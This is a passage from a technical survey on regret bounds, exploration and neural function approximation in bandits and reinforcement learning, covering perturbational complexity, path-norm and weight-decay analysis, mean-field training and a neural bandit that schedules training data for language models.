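This bound combines the theorem of Long and colleagues with the ratio A^h. The exponent of T no longer depends on the episode length, and exploration episodes give independent data. For H = 10 and two actions, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 2 × 10¹¹ episodes, compared with about 10³⁰ for ε-greedy with K = 10, ignoring the same factors.

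In a combination lock, for example, the learner earns a reward only after choosing correctly between two actions ten times in a row, and small misleading rewards make the greedy action wrong each time. With ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy episode opens the lock with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. A fully random episode opens it with probability 1/1,024. But ε-greedy can do better if greedy actions already lead to the right part of the environment, because it then needs only a few random steps from there.

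Long and Han note that practical systems mostly explore at random and often succeed, although the worst-case theory predicts exponential difficulty. They list reward shaping (adding intermediate rewards), experience replay and pretrained policies as possible explanations, which theorists have hardly studied. Shaping can be understood as lowering K, because a reward for each correct digit of the lock would let the learner find the digits one at a time.

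### When is mean-square accuracy enough?

Part of the mismatch comes from the greedy policy's abrupt choices. Long and Han analyse a softmax policy, which takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQₕ(s, a)). Let e be the sum over steps of the expected largest error |Q⋆ₕ − Qₕ| over actions, along the path of the softmax policy for the true Q⋆. The learned policy then falls short of optimal by at most

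H log A / β + 2βHe.

The best β gives a bound of 2H√(2e log A). The error now matters only along the path of one fixed policy, which does not depend on the learner's mistakes. But the bound scales with the square root of the error, so halving the bound requires cutting the error to a quarter. The learner still doesn't know in advance which states that policy visits.

Mean-square accuracy is enough when the concentration coefficient is finite, but a finite coefficient is not necessary. In *Perturbational Complexity by Distribution Mismatch*, Long and Han (2021) introduced a quantity that measures the difficulty more directly. In its simplest setting, the learner knows the transitions, has a simulator, and observes rewards with standard normal noise. The reward function is unknown but lies in the unit ball of an RKHS. Their later review extends the definition to the Barron space.

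Let ν be a sampling distribution, and let g be a function in the unit ball whose root mean square under ν is at most ε. If ε is about 1/√n, n samples from ν are not enough to tell reliably whether g has been added to the reward. Adding g can change the expected reward by at most the largest value of |E[g(s, a)]| under any state-action distribution that some policy can reach. The perturbational complexity Δ(ε) is the maximum of this value over all such g, with ν chosen to make this maximum as small as possible.

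With n samples, every algorithm has a worst-case expected error of at least Δ(n^(−1/2))/12 in its estimate of the optimal value. One method samples from the best distribution ν, fits the reward by least squares, and then plans with the known transitions. It finds a policy within order H·Δ(n^(−1/4)) of optimal, up to logarithmic factors. The two bounds evaluate Δ at different scales, so they do not determine the exact rate.

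If every concentration coefficient is at most κ, then Δ(ε) ≤ κε, and the upper bound decreases as n^(−1/4) in every dimension. Δ is also small when the eigenvalues decay quickly, as they do for the smooth kernels for which optimistic algorithms work.

The other extreme is a problem with one state, one step and actions on the whole sphere, where a policy can concentrate on any single action. A hidden bump in the Barron ball with height and radius of order θ has a mean square of about θ^(d+1) when ν is spread evenly, and no other ν gives a larger mean square for every bump location. Setting θ^(d+1) equal to 1/n gives θ = n^(−1/(d+1)), so the error is at least of that order, up to a constant depending on d. The average regret over the whole sphere falls at the same rate.

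A small number of actions does not always prevent this. Long and Han construct an environment with two actions, known deterministic transitions and a random initial state on the sphere. At each step of the episode, the action raises or lowers one angular coordinate of the state by δ, taking the coordinates in turn. The rewards lie in the unit ball of the kernel exp(−‖s − s′‖), whose eigenvalues decay at the same rate as those of the ReLU NTK. They prove that no bound of the form C_d · H^α · n^(−β), with α and β independent of the dimension, holds for all d, H and δ.

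With enough steps, a policy can bring almost every starting state close to a chosen target, and a small δ lets it hit the target precisely. A long sequence of binary choices therefore gives the learner as much freedom as choosing any point on the sphere, and the learner faces the same hidden peaks. Random transitions limit this freedom by spreading the states out again. Long and Han leave open how to extend the perturbational complexity to a learner that has no simulator and must reach each state by playing episodes.

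## Do networks trained by gradient descent meet the assumptions of these theorems?

Nobody has proved that networks trained by gradient descent meet these assumptions in general. The theorems for Barron balls assume that the learner finds the best network of bounded norm exactly, and no known efficient algorithm does this in high dimension. The theorems for the NTK cover gradient descent, but only for networks far wider than practical ones. Ordinary training with weight decay penalises something very close to the path norm, but it is not guaranteed to keep the norm small enough for the regret bounds to be useful.

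Small optimisation errors matter because they add up over a run. Suppose the learner's predictions differ from those of an exact regression method by δ in root mean square. By the triangle inequality, the square root of the total squared error rises from √R to at most √R + δ√T, and SquareCB's regret bound becomes

√(2ATR) + δ√(2A) · T.

A fixed δ therefore adds regret that grows linearly with T, just as a reward function outside the class does. To keep the T^(3/4) rate for a Barron ball, δ must shrink like T^(−1/4). For B = 1 and a million rounds, δ must be about 0.03.

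### A convex problem with too many variables

Fitting a function from a Barron ball is a convex problem if the unknown is the distribution ρ of neurons. The prediction E_ρ[u σ(w·x + c)] is linear in ρ, so the squared error is convex in ρ. The penalty, which is the mean size of a neuron, is also linear in ρ. However, the squared error need not be convex in the network's weights. For example, the network σ(x) + σ(−x) computes |x| exactly, and still does when its two neurons are swapped, but averaging the weights of these two versions neuron by neuron gives the zero function.

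Optimising over ρ is difficult because it ranges over all possible neurons. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for such problems, repeatedly adds the neuron whose output correlates best with the current errors. If we fix the set of data points on which the neuron is active, this correlation is linear in the neuron's weights and easy to maximise. But the learner has to consider every set of points on which some neuron can be active. Without biases, a thousand points in general position allow about a million such sets in three dimensions and about 5 × 10²¹ in ten.

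Liu and colleagues (2024) use a reformulation by Pilanci and Ergen that gives each of these sets its own block of weights. Training then becomes a convex program whose size is exponential in the rank of the data matrix. On noiseless data from a single ReLU neuron in three dimensions, the resulting learner improved at the same rate as kernel regression with the NTK. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and up to 300 training points, it had a much lower test error than the NTK. The full program for 300 such points could have more than 10⁴⁰ blocks, so presumably the solver used only a small selection of them. Liu and colleagues call the method inefficient and unstable, and they do not claim that it beats stochastic gradient descent. A bandit learner would also have to solve the program repeatedly as its data grow.

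### What weight decay does to the path norm

Practitioners usually train all the weights by gradient descent and add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of their squares. For a neuron u σ(w·x) without a bias,

½(u² + ‖w‖²) ≥ |u| ‖w‖,

with equality when |u| = ‖w‖. Rescaling the neuron changes the left side but neither the right side nor the function. At a minimum of the penalised loss every neuron is therefore balanced, and weight decay equals a path-norm penalty with Euclidean input weights. For example, the neuron 4σ(x₁ − x₂) has a decay penalty of ½(16 + 2) = 9, while |u| ‖w‖ is about 5.7. Multiplying the input weights by 1.68 and dividing the output weight by 1.68 lowers the penalty to 5.7 as well. *PathProx* (2022) proves that the two penalised problems have equivalent solutions, and uses this to design a training algorithm that works on the path norm directly.

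The equivalence holds at the minimum, which gradient descent may not reach. A weaker guarantee holds throughout training under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss on a fixed dataset, so the path norm never exceeds the initial penalised loss divided by the penalty strength λ. This is not enough for a regret bound. For n observations, λ is typically of order 1/√n, which allows a path norm of order √n. If the bound B on the path norm is √n, the complexity bound 2B√(2 ln(2d)/n) does not fall as n grows.

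The path norm also depends on the initialisation. With the NTK initialisation described earlier, the untrained network has a path norm of about 0.64√(md), or about 200 for 10,000 neurons and ten inputs. The weights barely move in the NTK regime, so the path norm stays close to that value whatever the network learns. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies gradient flow with weight decay for two-layer ReLU networks with a single input and large random starting weights. The initial path norm of these networks also grows as a power of the width, while the target in the main experiment has a path norm of 0.53.

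For very wide networks, the distance from the starting weights corresponds to the RKHS norm, so NeuralUCB penalises ‖θ − θ₀‖². *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) describes a common change in experiments, which is to penalise ‖θ‖² instead. With a two-layer ReLU network, this simpler penalty favours a small path norm, whereas the theorem requires a small NTK norm. The paper also retrains its network only every 20 rounds, for 50 gradient steps.

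### Neurons as a moving distribution

If the network's output has a factor 1/m instead of 1/√m, neurons can move far during training and the NTK approximation fails. In the mean-field view, such a network is, in the limit of infinite width, a distribution ρₜ of neurons that changes over time. Each neuron moves in the direction that reduces the loss, and its velocity depends on its own weights and on the whole network's errors.

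The loss is convex in ρ, but gradient descent cannot make full use of this. Convexity applies to mixtures, which can move probability from one neuron directly to any other, while gradient descent can only change each neuron's weights continuously. For example, a ReLU neuron that is inactive on all the data has zero gradient, so its weights never change unless weight decay shrinks them. Liu and colleagues cite mean-field convergence results that require a width exponential in n and d.

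The path norm grows at most in proportion to the training time t. With time suitably scaled, the loss falls at a rate equal to the mean squared speed of the neurons, so if the initial loss is L₀, the root-mean-square distance they travel by time t is at most √(L₀t). The linear bound follows because the size of a neuron is a product of two weights. By the earlier entropy estimate, approximating every function of bounded slope to within β requires a Barron norm of about β^(−(d+1)/2). So for some of these functions, the squared error at time t must still be at least of order t^(−4/(d+1)), up to logarithms.

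Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, proves that the error may fall no faster than t^(−4/(d−2)) in training time t, which is nearly the same exponent. At that rate, halving the error in 102 dimensions multiplies the training time by about 33 million. *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (2025) shows that targets that are slow to learn exist even among functions with several continuous derivatives, although the proof does not construct one.

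In experiments, gradient descent seems to do better on targets with a small Barron norm. Wojtowytsch found that training slowed as the dimension grew for general targets of bounded slope, but ran at about the same rate in every dimension for targets in the Barron space.

*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020), however, gives an exception, sin(d·x₁) with normally distributed inputs. Its Barron norm is polynomial in d, but training is exponentially slow for any method that learns only from approximate averages over the data, as gradient methods essentially do. To see why, suppose the target is sin(d ν·x) for an unknown unit vector ν. In ten dimensions, two such waves with directions 60 degrees apart have a correlation of about 2 × 10⁻²². The gradient therefore contains almost no information about ν until some neuron points in nearly the same direction.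 The survey calls the Barron space "very likely too large" for studying training. It also lists as an open question whether the network's Barron norm stays bounded during training when the target's norm is finite.

Some results avoid the infinite-width limit. *Gradient Descent in Neural Networks as Sequential Learning in RKBS* (Shilton, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that for smooth, bounded activations, each gradient step at any width matches a step of regularised learning in a Banach space of functions. But this space depends on the current weights, so it changes during training and does not provide the fixed norm ball required for a regret bound.

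### Online learning with a mean-field network

*Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks* (Bayraktar, Han and Zhang, 2026) bounds the regret of gradient training itself. The data arrive continuously and follow a diffusion, a random process driven by Brownian motion. The learner does not know the diffusion's coefficients. Each neuron follows the gradient of the current squared error, with weight decay of strength λ and random noise of strength β. Regret is measured against the best fixed distribution of neurons in hindsight, and the loss includes the weight penalty and an entropy term that favours spread-out distributions.

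If λ is large enough, the regret stays below a constant however long the run. The constant is half the expected squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the neurons must travel, between the starting distribution and the comparator. The proof resembles the one for online gradient descent: whenever the learner's loss is higher than the comparator's, the learner's distribution moves closer to the comparator by a corresponding amount. This requires a loss that is convex along paths that slide neurons, and a sufficient condition is

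λ ≥ 2(C_σ + C_z)κ,

where C_σ bounds a neuron's output, C_z bounds the outcomes and κ bounds the curvature of the output in the neuron's weights. A constant does not contradict the √T lower bounds, because those concern discrete rounds, where every step of finite size adds an error. A penalty this strong also keeps the comparator's weights small, so the comparator itself may predict poorly.

Without this convexity, the bounds of Bayraktar and colleagues grow linearly with T. They argue that sublinear regret is not to be expected, since independent shocks keep changing the data. Their condition is now

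λβ · exp(−4(C_σ² + C_σC_z)/β) > 8C_σ²C₁²,

where C₁ bounds the neuron's gradient. For networks of N neurons, a similar condition gives an additional regret of order T/N. The width needed for a given average error therefore does not grow with T, in contrast to the powers of T in the NTK theorems, although the constant depends strongly on β. All these results assume smooth neurons with bounded output, which excludes ReLU.

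The simulations are far from meeting the second condition, as Bayraktar and colleagues acknowledge. By default they use λ = 0.1, β = 0.02 and 80 tanh neurons, whereas the condition would require β to be about 88 if all the constants equaled 1. In one experiment, the learner tracked a network of 100 neurons whose weights drifted over 1,000 time steps. The learner's mean squared test error over 30 trials was 0.034, compared with 0.041 for a network fitted to the whole history at once and about 0.047 for always predicting zero.

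Cumulative regret against the best distribution at each instant grew linearly, which is consistent with the bound. Increasing the width from 80 to 200 neurons made little difference. Test error was lowest at intermediate settings, near β = 0.02 and λ = 0.05. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the regret, including the penalty, by about 20%, whereas the theoretical bound falls as λ grows.

### A neural bandit in language-model training

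Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use a neural bandit to choose training data for a language model. In each round the model writes eight answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program checks whether they are correct. A small network, the scheduler, receives ten numbers about each answer, such as its length and how often training has already used it, and predicts how much the model would gain from training on that answer. An ε-greedy rule selects the answers with the highest predictions or, with probability ε, the newest ones. The scheduler's reward is the rise in the model's average score from one batch to the next, minus a penalty if the model's output becomes too random.

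Their theorem bounds the expected regret by order

√T · (d̃ + S√d̃ + 1),

up to logarithms. Here d̃ is the effective dimension of the scheduler's NTK matrix G, and S = √(rᵀG⁻¹r) for the vector r of all candidates' rewards. S has the same role as the norm term in NeuralUCB.

The experiments used Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, six mathematics benchmarks and three training methods (GRPO, DAPO and GSPO). Choosing from a buffer of recent answers raised the average score by 4.0%, 8.5% and 1.7% for the three methods, respectively. Keeping only the best 30% of the newest answers raised it by 5.0%, 5.8% and 2.0%, and halved the time spent updating the model. Scores improved in 16 of the 18 combinations of model, method and selection rule. With the 4-billion-parameter model, random selection from the buffer scored 1.0, 4.3 and 3.4 points lower than the scheduler, so the learned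 predictions help.

These gains do not test the regret theorem. The theorem covers selecting one answer per round, while the experiments select hundreds. In the proof, ε falls to zero after √T rounds, or about 22 rounds in a run of 500. In the experiments, ε never falls below 0.2 for GRPO and DAPO or 0.005 for GSPO, and a fixed ε allows linear regret. The proof also requires a network width of order T¹⁰, which for 500 rounds is about 10²⁷ neurons. Lu and colleagues report neither d̃ nor S, so it is unclear whether the bound is below T.

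The proof has a gap. At the required width, every network the scheduler can reach during training, including the untrained one, makes predictions within order 1/T of the others. The same argument would therefore prove the same regret bound for a scheduler that never learns. But an untrained network may score the worse of two kinds of answer higher in every round, and its regret is then linear in T even if d̃ and S are small.

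### Measuring the quantities in the bounds

Measuring these quantities during a run would take little compute. NeuralUCB already computes the uncertainty q(xₜ) in every round, and the sum of log(1 + q(xₜ)²) is the log-determinant in its regret bound. When researchers turn a labelled dataset into a bandit problem, they know the reward of every action, so they can also compute S. *Path-SGD* (2015) shows that a single forward pass can compute the path norm, even in a deep ReLU network. Recording the path norm during Q-learning would show whether the fitted Q-functions stay within a fixed norm bound.

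Values of the effective dimension d̃ from different papers are not directly comparable. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) defines it without the divisor log(1 + TA/λ) that Zhou and colleagues use, which is about 10.6 with 10,000 rounds, four actions and λ = 1. Sun and colleagues note that d̃ cannot grow with T if the same A actions are available in every round, so a small value measured in that setting is little evidence about problems where new actions keep appearing. The algorithm in *Neural Logistic Bandits* also takes S as an input, so the user has to guess the norm before the run.
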